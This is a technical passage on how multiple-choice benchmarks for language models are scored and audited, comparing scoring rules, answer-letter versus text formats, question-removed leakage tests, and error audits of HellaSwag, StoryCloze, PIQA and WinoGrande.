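Different scoring rules can pick different answers to the same question. An invented example is "What does an astronomer use to see the moons of Jupiter?", with the options "maps", "the other side of the moon" and "large lenses".

Suppose a model gives "maps" a probability of 0.01. It gives the six tokens of "the other side of the moon" probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60, and the two tokens of "large lenses" 0.001 and 0.05. After the bare prompt "Answer:", it gives the three phrases probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0000042 and 0.00000005.

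| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Sum after "Answer:" only | Unconditional normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maps | 1 | **−4.61** | −4.61 | −8.52 | 3.91 |
| the other side of the moon | 6 | −6.99 | **−1.16** | −12.38 | 5.39 |
| large lenses | 2 | −9.90 | −4.95 | −16.81 | **6.91** |

Sum scoring picks "maps" because it is short. Mean scoring picks "the other side of the moon" because most of its words are easy to predict from the ones before, which raises its average. Unconditional normalisation picks the right answer, "large lenses", because it is 1,000 times more probable after the question than after the bare prompt, compared with about 220 times for "the other side of the moon" and 50 times for "maps".

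That rule can also fail, because the question might raise the probability of a nonsense option that repeats one of its words, such as "Jupiter soup", more than that of any sensible answer.

### Choosing a rule by its score

OpenAI used mean scoring on ReCoRD for GPT-3. Artetxe and colleagues switched to sum scoring because the mean "worked worse" in their early trials, but they don't report by how much or on which models.

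One argument for choosing this way is that a rule that gives many models higher scores is probably drawing out more of what they know, since a model can't easily get thousands of questions right by accident. But a rule can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters raised the score of Pythia 1B, a small open model, from 56.6% to 61.1%. The division favors "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no", and dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero. Gu and colleagues, who ran that comparison, call the gain accidental and don't use the rule there.

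The switch also affects the comparisons in the ReCoRD column of the 2021 table. The GPT-3 scores came from OpenAI's paper, while Meta scored its own models with its own rule. Meta's team could not reproduce OpenAI's results on SuperGLUE, the collection that includes ReCoRD, and OpenAI confirmed that it had used a different protocol. A one-point gap on ReCoRD between the two companies' models therefore means very little. The comparison between Meta's dense and mixture-of-experts models is safer, because both used the same rule. The effect on the average is also small, since each point on ReCoRD moves it by a sixth of a point.

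Gu and colleagues chose scoring rules more carefully for their evaluation standard, OLMES. They tested four rules on 15 base models, then fixed one rule per test for every model. On the tests that overlap with the Meta suite, this lowered scores by at most 0.2 points on average compared with picking the best rule for each model, which would have made the models harder to compare.

### Surface form competition

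Holtzman and colleagues suggest that raw probabilities do badly because different wordings of one answer share a fixed amount of probability, and the test counts only one of them. They call this surface form competition. In one commonsense question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give the idea of a bath a high probability, but most of it goes to "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which aren't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets what is left, so "puddle" can score higher.

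Their remedy was a version of unconditional normalisation with a neutral prompt suited to each task, such as "because" for a question about causes. They compared it with sum and mean scoring in zero-shot tests on four GPT-3 models. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest of these models on the three tests that are also in the Meta suite.

| Test | GPT-3 model | Sum | Mean | Unconditional normalisation |
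|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | smallest | 66.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| StoryCloze | largest | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | smallest | 34.5 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| HellaSwag | largest | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA | smallest | 17.2 | 27.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenBookQA | largest | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

On OpenBookQA, the smallest model with normalisation beats the largest with sum scoring by almost ten points. With sum scoring, the smallest model does worse than guessing, because the right answers tend to be unusual phrases.

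HellaSwag shows the opposite effect, with the largest model scoring almost 24 points lower under normalisation than under the mean. Holtzman and colleagues examined the questions and concluded that many wrong endings are strange in themselves, as well as a poor match for the opening. A strange ending has a low probability with or without the opening, so dividing one probability by the other removes a useful sign that the ending is wrong.

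The model sizes in that study are doubtful. It reports a HellaSwag score of 41.4% for its smallest model, labeled as 2.7 billion parameters, but OpenAI's published score for that size is 62.8%. OpenAI never said what size each model in its paid service was, so outsiders had to guess. The smallest model was probably much smaller than its label.

Normalisation was best or tied for best on most of the 16 question sets they tried, though the share fell from 87% with the smallest GPT-3 model to 62.5% with the largest. This is better evidence that normalisation helps than that competition between wordings is the problem it fixes. To test for competition, they rewrote the cause-and-effect questions of COPA so that the options came first and the scored text was identical for each, as in suffix scoring. With only one text to score, wordings can't compete, and all the rules give the same result. But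 for the four GPT-3 models, accuracy under sum scoring changed by only 0.0, +1.0, −0.2 and −1.6 points. If competition had been causing many wrong answers, removing it should have helped more. Normalisation on the original questions still beat the rewritten version by over five points for three of the four models, and they attributed this to the original wording being more natural.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put a limit on the effect. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options and call the total *M*. Whatever the model gives to other wordings can be at most 1 − M. If *a*₁ is the top option and *a*₂ the runner-up, competition can't change the choice when

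1 − M < P(a₁ | q) − P(a₂ | q)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 is left, so "whirlpool bath" would still score higher even if all of the remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle". This limit on competition is useless for the usual zero-shot prompt. In the kettle example earlier, the four endings had a total probability below 0.01, so almost any amount of competition was possible.

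Listing the options in the prompt raises *M* a lot. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But accuracy did not always rise with *M*. On OpenBookQA, across prompts with zero to eight examples, the rank correlation between accuracy and *M* was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and −0.50 for the base GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters. The GPT-3 model was most accurate with prompts that left most of the probability on wordings other than the answer options.

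Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that normalisation penalises an answer that suits many questions, even when it is right, because such an answer has a high unconditional probability. They still found that normalisation always helped when the prompt left out the options, and they recommended it for base models. For instruction-tuned models, they recommended listing the options with letters and not normalising. Normalisation works on tests like OpenBookQA, but competition between wordings is probably only part of the reason.

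### Length, characters and bytes

Length still affects the result under mean scoring, which is meant to prevent this. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model from Meta, had an accuracy of 0.72 on HellaSwag when the right ending was the longest of the four and 0.59 when it was not. The first few tokens of a text are harder to predict than later ones, so the average rises as the text gets longer.

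The right ending is the longest in only about 23% of HellaSwag's questions, so a program that always picked the longest would do slightly worse than guessing. The bias helps the model on that 23% and probably hurts it on the rest. Some of the gap may not come from bias, since a longer right ending gives the model more text that fits the opening.

Many published scores divide by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness normally reports two accuracies for a multiple-choice test: "acc", which uses the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities, and "acc_norm", which divides that sum by the answer's length in characters. The usual argument for characters is that the number of tokens depends on how each model splits up text. Gu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters, because the program only ranks the options of one question for one model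 at a time.

Some evaluations divide an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A plain English letter takes one byte, so this gives the same score as dividing by characters unless the answer has accents, curly quotation marks or other special symbols. Chizhov and colleagues found that byte-normalized scores also rise with answer length on HellaSwag.

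The next table gives the average accuracy of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested. The models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and each prompt included five solved examples.

| Test | Sum | Per token | Per character | Unconditional normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |

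Dividing by length matters far more on HellaSwag than on PIQA because HellaSwag's options differ more in length. The shortest option is on average 43% shorter than the longest in HellaSwag but only 8% shorter in PIQA, where the two solutions are nearly the same text. Unconditional normalisation lowers the PIQA score by 13 points, probably because a solution that doesn't work often sounds odd even without the goal, as wrong endings do in HellaSwag.

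Scoring per token instead of per character can reverse a ranking, though the difference looks minor on average. On HellaSwag, MPT-7B beat Falcon-7B by 79.6% to 79.0% when scored per character but lost by 76.5% to 78.4% when scored per token. Both are open models of the same size, so the scoring rule could change which one someone chooses.

### Scoring the text or asking for a letter

All the rules so far score the text of each option separately. The exam format asks for a letter instead, so length and wording no longer matter, and the model can compare the options with each other. But it must have learned how such exams work. Gu and colleagues tested the same models in both formats. Each cell gives the accuracy from scoring the text, then from asking for a letter.

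| Base model | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 48.0 / 23.6 | 68.9 / 52.2 | 52.7 / 50.4 | 40.4 / 26.0 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 70.3 / 52.4 | 75.6 / 62.8 | 65.7 / 53.5 | 51.0 / 56.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.0 / 27.7 | 79.0 / 50.5 | 71.3 / 49.0 | 55.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 / 63.8 | 81.6 / 77.3 | 76.2 / 61.6 | 56.2 / 77.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.5 / 89.1 | 83.1 / 91.6 | 84.1 / 79.6 | 69.0 / 93.4 |

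For the 1-billion-parameter models in the study, the letter format gave scores near guessing, so only the text format was informative. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the letter format gave much higher scores on OpenBookQA for the stronger models, while the text format gave higher scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. At 70 billion, the letter format was also ahead on PIQA, the two were level on HellaSwag, and the text format was still ahead on WinoGrande. The text format probably keeps its advantage up to larger sizes on HellaSwag and WinoGrande because both involve finishing a passage, which is what base models are trained to do.

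Size is only a rough guide, though, and a model's training seems to matter at least as much. Falcon 7B scored near chance with letters, but StableLM 2, less than a quarter of its size, did not. Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B, which is smaller still, did better on OpenBookQA with letters than with text. Two versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B, trained differently, scored 27.0% and 68.6% on OpenBookQA with letters. During training, the newer version scored near chance on lettered questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, until it had seen about 400 billion tokens. After that, its scores with letters quickly overtook its scores with text.

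Wiegreffe's 2023 advice to hide the options from base models has therefore dated. It would cost Llama 3 8B 21 points on OpenBookQA.

The format can still change which of the larger models scores higher. Chizhov and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 on HellaSwag. With mean scoring, OLMo 2 scored 0.87 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.84. When the prompt listed all four endings and the models wrote the number of the best one, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.92 and OLMo 2 scored 0.86.

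Reporting the better of the two formats, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* does, avoids penalising a model for a format it can't use, but it slightly inflates scores when the formats are about equally good. If both had the same true accuracy and independent errors, taking the higher score would add about 1.2 points on OpenBookQA. The actual increase is smaller because both formats use the same questions, so their errors aren't independent.

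### Which published scores are comparable

On the science test ARC-Challenge, a change in scoring method can easily look like an improvement in the model. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored almost the same on the Hugging Face leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources gave the models 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of each answer, while Meta asked for the answer's letter.

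When two papers report very different scores for the same model, the gap usually comes from the procedure. The scoring rule or the format can account for a difference of 10 to 25 points on OpenBookQA, and for one of similar size on HellaSwag. PIQA scores are fairly comparable as long as neither paper used unconditional normalisation or answer letters. WinoGrande scores are the most comparable of the four, because every form of length normalisation gives the same answer there, although answer letters still lower the score of most base models.

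Small changes to the prompt matter less than the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues reworded the prompts slightly, swapped three of the five solved examples, and did both at once, for five models on PIQA, OpenBookQA and the easier ARC set. The largest spread was 2.8 points, for Pythia 1B on OpenBookQA. That is still larger than the differences many papers discuss. Xian's memory designs, for example, differed by about half a point on PIQA. Such a small difference can be meaningful only if the same program ran both models in the same way.

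A report that wants other people to compare their scores with its own has to give:

- the exact model, and whether it is a base or instruction-tuned version
- the set of questions and how many of them the program used
- the full prompt, with the number of solved examples and how the authors chose them
- whether the program scored the text of each option, compared letters or read a written reply
- for text, the scoring rule, including what it divides by and the neutral prompt if there is one
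- whether the authors tried other rules or formats and kept the best

Naming the evaluation program does not identify the scoring rule, because the harness alone produces two different HellaSwag scores for one model. The average score of Gu's 15 models was 17 points lower with sum scoring than with per-character scoring. *Catwalk* (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) presents an evaluation program that can run one model on one dataset in several styles, including a separate one just for reproducing the harness's numbers exactly.

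Some recent papers give their exact prompts and scoring rules. Javat and Kazakov, for example, put theirs in an appendix. They allowed their new design to lose at most one point on a four-test average, so a reader who used a different scoring rule could easily reach a different conclusion about whether it passed.

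## Tests in which the question is removed

Part of an answer's log-likelihood has nothing to do with the question. In the kettle example, "drinks the stove" would be an improbable ending after almost any opening, while "washes the dog" would be plausible after many. If most of a test's wrong answers are like the first, a model can score well without reading the questions. To check for this, researchers give the model only the answer options, or replace the question with filler text. If the model's accuracy stays well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer.

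For a zero-shot model, one equation separates the two parts of the score:

log P(a | q) = log P(a) + log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

An answer's log-likelihood given the question is its log-likelihood without the question plus the amount by which the question raises or lowers it. Sum scoring ranks the options by this total, and mean scoring ranks them by the total divided by the answer's length. A question-removed test ranks them by the first term alone, and unconditional normalisation ranks them by the second.

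Some researchers instead train a classifier on labelled right and wrong answers before the test. The classifier can learn any regular difference between them, even one that makes the right answers less probable. A zero-shot model relies only on the probabilities it already assigns, so it may not be able to use every difference the classifier finds.

### StoryCloze without the story

Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,366 labelled endings from the StoryCloze development questions, and it chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without the story. Cai, Tu and Gimpel independently got 72.5% from the endings alone in the same year. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) also found that features of the endings worked well by themselves, while measures of an ending's similarity to the story worked poorly.

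One of the strongest clues was that wrong endings start with a name more often than right ones do. Wrong endings also finish on a common noun more often, while right endings more often finish on a past-tense verb or contain "and". In one question, Ramona is unhappy in her job and sets up an interview for another. The right ending, in which she gets the job, starts with "She", and the wrong one starts with "Ramona". Using only four-character sequences, the classifier labelled single endings correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the full version.

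The style seems to depend on the writing task as well as the writer. The classifier was also 68.5% accurate at telling a story's original last sentence from a right ending that another worker had added later, although both are sensible endings. As a control, Schwartz and colleagues ran the classifier on COPA, whose writers were told to be brief and avoid names and slang. It scored 53.2%, close to guessing. COPA has only 1,000 questions, so the classifier also had less to learn from.

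In the same study, Schwartz and colleagues trained a small language model on about 100,000 complete stories, with no examples of wrong endings. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story gave 55% accuracy. Dividing that probability by the ending's probability without the story raised accuracy to 67.7%. The endings' own probabilities had lowered the language model's accuracy, even though a classifier could score 72.4% from clues in the endings alone.

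Sharma and colleagues looked for more of these clues before they rebuilt the test. Right endings had a more positive tone than wrong ones, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But a classifier that used only tone, length and sentence complexity scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing. One that used short sequences of words scored 69.7%, so most of the clues were in the wording. For example, "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because it comes to mind first when a writer needs a wrong object.

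Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In the first, writers followed the old procedure but were told to stay on topic, match the tone of the two endings where possible and keep their lengths within two words of each other. In the second, a worker edited the story's own last sentence until the story no longer made sense, without just adding "not". A classifier that saw only the endings scored 70.9% on the first kind and 69.5% on the second, only slightly below the 71.5% it had scored on the old test. They chose the second method and had people check the questions as before.

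On the finished test, the endings-only classifier scored 64.4%, so the rebuilding removed about a third of its lead over guessing. The best system on the old test, which also read the story, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the endings-only classifier. This suggests that much of its earlier success came from the endings too.

Stronger models did better from the new endings alone. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports 82.0% on the rebuilt test with the whole story and 69.1% with only the endings. On the old test, one model scored 77.8% with the story and 75.9% without it, and a stronger one scored 90.1% and 80.6%. The stronger models did use the story, but mainly its last sentence, and removing that sentence lowered accuracy more than removing any other. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) had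 already reported higher accuracy with the last sentence than with all four. Relying on the last sentence may be reasonable, since what happens just before the ending naturally matters most.

The zero-shot suite still uses the old version. All the endings-only scores above come from systems trained on labelled endings, so they don't show how much of GPT-3's 83.2% came from the endings alone. Wrong endings often start with a name, but a zero-shot model hasn't been trained to spot this, so the pattern helps the model only if it also makes those endings less probable as ordinary text.

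### SWAG and HellaSwag without the opening

Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BERT on several altered versions of SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor. BERT scored 86.7% with the full questions and 74.8% with only the four endings. Chance is 25%, so BERT kept about four fifths of its lead over guessing without seeing the opening. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier system scored on the intact questions.

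Shuffled words with no opening give very little information about what happens next in a video, so BERT must have been recognising the word choices of the machine that wrote the wrong endings. But each of these scores comes from a copy of BERT trained on the corresponding altered version. A copy trained only on endings will learn to use any clue in them, while a copy that also has the openings may rely on those clues less. The 74.8% shows how well a trained model can do from the endings alone, but not how the copy that scored 86.7% reached its answers.

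HellaSwag's better generator and filter were meant to close this gap, at least for models like BERT. Chizhov and colleagues tested whether newer models can still answer without the opening. They ran ten open models, eight with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, on all 10,042 development questions without fine-tuning. In one version they removed the opening and its activity label, and in another they replaced both with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. All ten models took the test with mean scoring. The two larger ones also took it in a written format, in which they saw all four endings together and gave the number of the best one.

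The table shows six of the results for the version with nothing in place of the opening. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and format | Right with opening | Right without | Same answer both times | Right only with opening | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, mean scoring | 45 | 37 | 71 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mean scoring | 62 | 47 | 69 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, mean scoring | 84 | 62 | 71 | 24 | 2 |
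| OLMo 2 32B, mean scoring | 87 | 65 | 74 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 92 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 5 |

On average, the models gave the same answer with and without the opening on 68% of the questions. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the opening doesn't play a decisive role in those questions, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure common sense.

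The overlap is larger than chance would produce. If Llama's two sets of answers were unrelated, they would match on only about 36% of the questions, given how often each set is right. Pythia chose the same wrong ending both times on 39% of the questions, so the ending often influenced its choice more than the opening did. OLMo 2 32B with mean scoring did this on only 9%.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the question. Under mean scoring, the ending's own log-likelihood is part of the score with or without the question, so some agreement is inevitable. A question can also have two sufficient clues. If the right ending is the only one that describes a possible event and the only one that follows from the opening, a model or a person using both clues would give the same answer without the opening.

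The questions where the model's answer changed are more informative. If the opening were irrelevant, removing it would fix about as many answers as it broke. For Qwen 2.5 32B with mean scoring, removing it broke about 2,400 answers and fixed about 200. Restoring the opening raised accuracy by 22 points for both of the 32-billion-parameter models, so they clearly use it. A 2022 paper by Srikanth and Rudinger on older sentence-pair tests makes the same distinction in its title, which says that models can ignore context, "but they don't".

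Chizhov and colleagues also counted how many of ten models got each question right without the opening. All ten did on 18% of the questions, or about 1,800. Ten independent guessers would all be right less than once in 10,000 questions, so the endings of these questions point to the answer. At least one model was right on 75% of the questions, but this is weak evidence against HellaSwag, because at least one of ten independent guessers would be right on 94%.

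### Gopher on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and on five smaller models. They scored each answer with the question and then without it, using mean scoring both times. For WinoGrande, removing the question left only the text from the blank onwards, such as "GPS got turned off". The table gives accuracy without the question, then with it.

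| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 | 60.2 / 62.6 | 48.5 / 51.3 |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 | 62.1 / 65.5 | 50.8 / 52.0 |
| about 400 million | 35.6 / 44.1 | 65.9 / 70.9 | 49.9 / 52.2 |
| about 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 | 68.4 / 74.4 | 49.7 / 58.1 |
| about 7 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 | 70.0 / 77.4 | 52.4 / 64.6 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 / 79.1 | 73.2 / 80.5 | 50.8 / 71.1 |

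PIQA leaks its answers the most, since even the smallest model picked the right solution 60% of the time without seeing the goal. Increasing the model from 7 to 280 billion parameters raised accuracy by 3.1 points with the goal and 3.2 points without it, so the whole gain could have come from judging the solutions on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found that always choosing the longest answer did no better than guessing, so length alone doesn't explain the leak.

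On HellaSwag, the score rose by 51 points from the smallest model to the largest with the opening included, and by 31 points with it removed. HellaSwag also contributes more than any other test to the rise in the six-test average as models grow. If Meta's models behaved like Gopher, a good part of that rise came from getting better at telling right endings from wrong ones without the opening.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging common sense by the gap between a model's scores with and without the question. For Gopher, the gap is 22.1 points on HellaSwag, 20.3 on WinoGrande and only 7.3 on PIQA. This measure overcorrects for the leak, because it gives no credit for any question the model could answer from the options alone, even if it would also have worked out the answer from the question. The gap on PIQA hardly grew after 7 billion parameters, but larger models may still have learned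 more about physical objects.

A more recent model shows the same pattern. Chizhov and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on all three tests with the same program:

| Test | Chance level | With the question | Without it | With filler text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

Without the question, Gemma kept about three quarters of its lead over guessing on HellaSwag and PIQA, and none of it on WinoGrande. Replacing the question with filler text lowered its HellaSwag score by another 12 points. A model that has just read mock Latin probably expects more of it, which distorts the probability of the first few English words, so the measured size of a leak depends on what replaces the question. On HellaSwag, Gemma's answers matched its answers to the full questions 59% of the time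 when the opening was missing and 56% when filler replaced it, both lower than the average for the ten models.

Chizhov and colleagues also ran Gemma on the English part of Global PIQA, a newer multilingual test with cleaner text. Gemma scored 84.6% with the goal and 79.7% without it. The English part has only about 100 questions, so the scores are uncertain by about four points, but there is no sign that the cleaner text removed the leak.

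### Why WinoGrande passes

Any fixed rule that uses only WinoGrande's options gets exactly one question right in each pair of twins, because the twins have the same options and opposite answers. The only exceptions are questions whose twin was filtered out.

The words after the blank could still reveal the answer, since they differ between the twins. The human checks had screened for this, and Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested the final set by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on only the part of each sentence from two words before the blank to the end. On the test questions, BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, compared with 64.9% and 79.1% with the whole sentence. This is a stricter check than Gopher's, because both models were fine-tuned on the shortened sentences.

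The older Winograd puzzles have less protection against shortcuts. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite an estimate that 13.5% of them can be solved by simple word associations. In a similar puzzle from another collection, lions ate the zebras because "they" are predators, and the word "predators" is associated with lions regardless of who ate whom. *Back to Square One* (2021) is about detecting such artefacts in Winograd-style tests and separating them from common sense.

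Gemma's result of 49.8% is less informative than it looks. Its score with the full sentence, 58.9%, is low for a model of its size, since Falcon 7B scored 71.3% in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Chizhov and colleagues describe WinoGrande's answers as single words, so their program may have scored the names instead of the words after the blank. If so, the version without the question compared only the probabilities of two names, and WinoGrande's twin sentences are designed to make that comparison useless.

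A question-removed test also can't detect a pattern that links the question to the answer. The flawed sentence about the monkey who loved the balls and ignored the blocks passes this test, because a model needs both halves to match "exciting" with "loved". Models score at chance on WinoGrande without the sentence, so they have to combine its parts to do better, but they may be doing so by a crude rule.

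### OpenBookQA and ReCoRD

Besides the OpenBookQA network that picked the odd one out, Mihaylov and colleagues trained one that ignored the question and learned to recognise plausible answers. Simple networks of this sort reached about 48% accuracy. In 2018, the best network that read the question but had no outside facts scored only about two points higher. Existing science question-answering systems, which had not trained on OpenBookQA, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

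These networks had learned from the training questions, and a zero-shot model can't use the same clues so easily. Meta's suite scores OpenBookQA with unconditional normalisation, which subtracts the answer's log-likelihood after "Answer:". When the question is removed, leaving only "Answer:", all four options therefore score exactly zero. The questions can still be flawed, because a wrong answer unrelated to the topic, such as Silly Putty in a question about magma, is easy to reject once the model has the topic.

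For ReCoRD, Zhang and colleagues report no baseline without the passage, but the examples in their paper suggest that some questions don't need it. In one example, a man on a beach introduces himself. The question calls him "Mr Chalmers" and one of the candidate names is William Scott Chalmers, so a reader can answer from the question and the list of names. In another, Hantuchova breaks Williams' serve twice and leads the second set before somebody "hit her stride". The candidates include Daniela Hantuchova and Venus Williams, and the question alone makes Williams the obvious choice.

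Zhang and colleagues correctly classify both questions as needing common sense, since the reader has to know that people introduce themselves when they meet, or that a tennis player who falls behind may recover. But neither question tests whether the reader understands the passage. Two examples can't show how common this is. A useful baseline would remove the passage and keep the sentence and the candidate names.

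### How a model can answer without the question

A high score without the question has at least three possible explanations. The model may have used an artefact, such as the style of a machine-written ending. It may have applied common sense to the options themselves, for example to reject a household tip that could not work for any purpose. Or it may have inferred the probable question from the options. The title of a 2024 paper by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, *Artifacts or Abduction*, contrasts the first explanation with the last, since abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence.

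A HellaSwag question that Chizhov and colleagues use in their prompt shows how a model could narrow down the answer without seeing the opening. In the four endings, a man wraps a pair of skis, rips tiles off, holds a Rubik's cube or starts pulling up roofing on a roof. Two of the four are about taking apart something like a roof, so the missing opening is probably about a roof. A model could use that guess to rule out the other two endings, even if the endings had no flaws in their writing.

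A model can make this kind of inference only if it sees the options together, and Meta's method scores each one separately. The 62% that Qwen 2.5 32B scored without the opening under mean scoring must therefore come from each ending on its own. It scored 70% when it saw all four endings together, which fits the idea that comparing them helps. But OLMo 2 32B fell from 65% to 50%, so it is not clear that models generally gain from the comparison.

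Chizhov and colleagues found that removing the opening affected the WikiHow questions less than the video captions. They suggest that a reader can get a general idea of the situation from a single WikiHow ending because those endings are longer. The wrong endings are on the same topic, though, so knowing the situation helps only a model that can also tell which ending makes sense in it.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a check for abduction. The model sees only the options, picks an answer, explains its choice and guesses the missing question. In a second prompt, a model compares the guess with the real question. The two match if they mean the same thing, or if someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. A right answer suggests abduction if the guess matches, and a clue in the options if it doesn't.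 This evidence is imperfect, because a model may pick its answer first and invent a suitable question afterwards.

Testing people the same way would help separate the other two explanations. If people who saw only PIQA's solutions also picked the right one three times in four, the leak would mostly come from ordinary physical knowledge. If they did little better than guessing, Gemma's 77.1% would probably come from patterns in the text that people don't notice.

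## Audits of the questions for errors

Scores alone can't show why a question is easy or hard, so someone has to read it and check for faults such as a wrong answer key, a second right answer, garbled text or an obviously wrong distractor. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, surveyed over 100 commonsense tests in 2023 and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found widespread quality problems.

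### Is 36% or 85% of HellaSwag faulty?

In 2023 Edwin Chen reviewed HellaSwag on the blog of Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Workers read 300 random questions from the development set and found errors in 107 of them, or 36%. In one question, men are playing lacrosse, and the ending marked correct has them "running side to side of the ield". An ending marked wrong has them running around in a field playing lacrosse, which fits just as well and has no typo. In another question, about getting good grades in economics, a wrong ending recommends subscribing to Shakespeare's journals.

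The first question is unfair, because a good reader could easily pick the "wrong" ending. The second is too easy, because a reader can reject Shakespeare's journals without reading the opening. The workers counted either fault as an error, and the review doesn't give separate counts.

Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag development questions. They told it which ending was meant to be right and asked it about eleven possible faults and judgements. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini flagged for each of the main faults.

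| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the opening | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| At least one implausible wrong ending | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| Right ending makes no sense after the opening | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Several right endings | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
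| Another ending is better than the keyed one | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The 85.1% covers only one fault, a wrong ending that is itself incoherent or garbled. The 36% covers both that fault and the presence of more than one right answer, so it should be at least as high. Most of the gap must come from how strictly the readers judged.

Chizhov and colleagues also had two people label 100 of the questions. The two agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question had an implausible wrong ending. Judging from the published agreement figures, one person flagged about 90 of the 100 questions for this fault, the other about 30, and Gemini about 80. The share of questions with this fault could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how strict the labeler is. The lower end is close to what Surge AI's workers found.

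The figures for wrong endings are also high because each question has three of them, and one bad ending is enough to flag the question. If language errors occurred independently in wrong endings, about 32% of those endings would need an error for 68.6% of questions to be flagged. That is still more than the 24.1% for right endings, but the gap is much smaller than the one in the table. Errors probably cluster in certain questions, in which case the share of wrong endings with errors is higher than 32%.

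### Which errors raise scores and which lower them

A typo makes text less probable, so a typo in a wrong ending helps a model that scores endings by their likelihood, and one in the right ending hurts it. Chizhov and colleagues measured this effect by comparing accuracy on the flagged questions with accuracy on the whole test. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Qwen was also tested by having it write the number of its chosen ending.

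| Questions | Llama 3.2 1B, mean scoring | Qwen 2.5 32B, mean scoring | Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 84 | 92 |
| Language errors in the opening | 59 | 79 | 90 |
| Language errors in the right ending | 52 | 79 | 93 |
| Right ending makes no sense after the opening | 47 | 67 | 67 |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 65 | 86 | 93 |
| Implausible wrong ending | 64 | 86 | 93 |

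Typos in the right ending lowered Qwen's score by five points under mean scoring, which compares the likelihoods of the endings, but did not lower it when the model saw all four endings and wrote its answer. Part of a model's HellaSwag score under mean scoring therefore depends on how it reacts to bad spelling. Right endings that made no sense lowered Qwen's score more, by 17 points under mean scoring and 25 in the written format.

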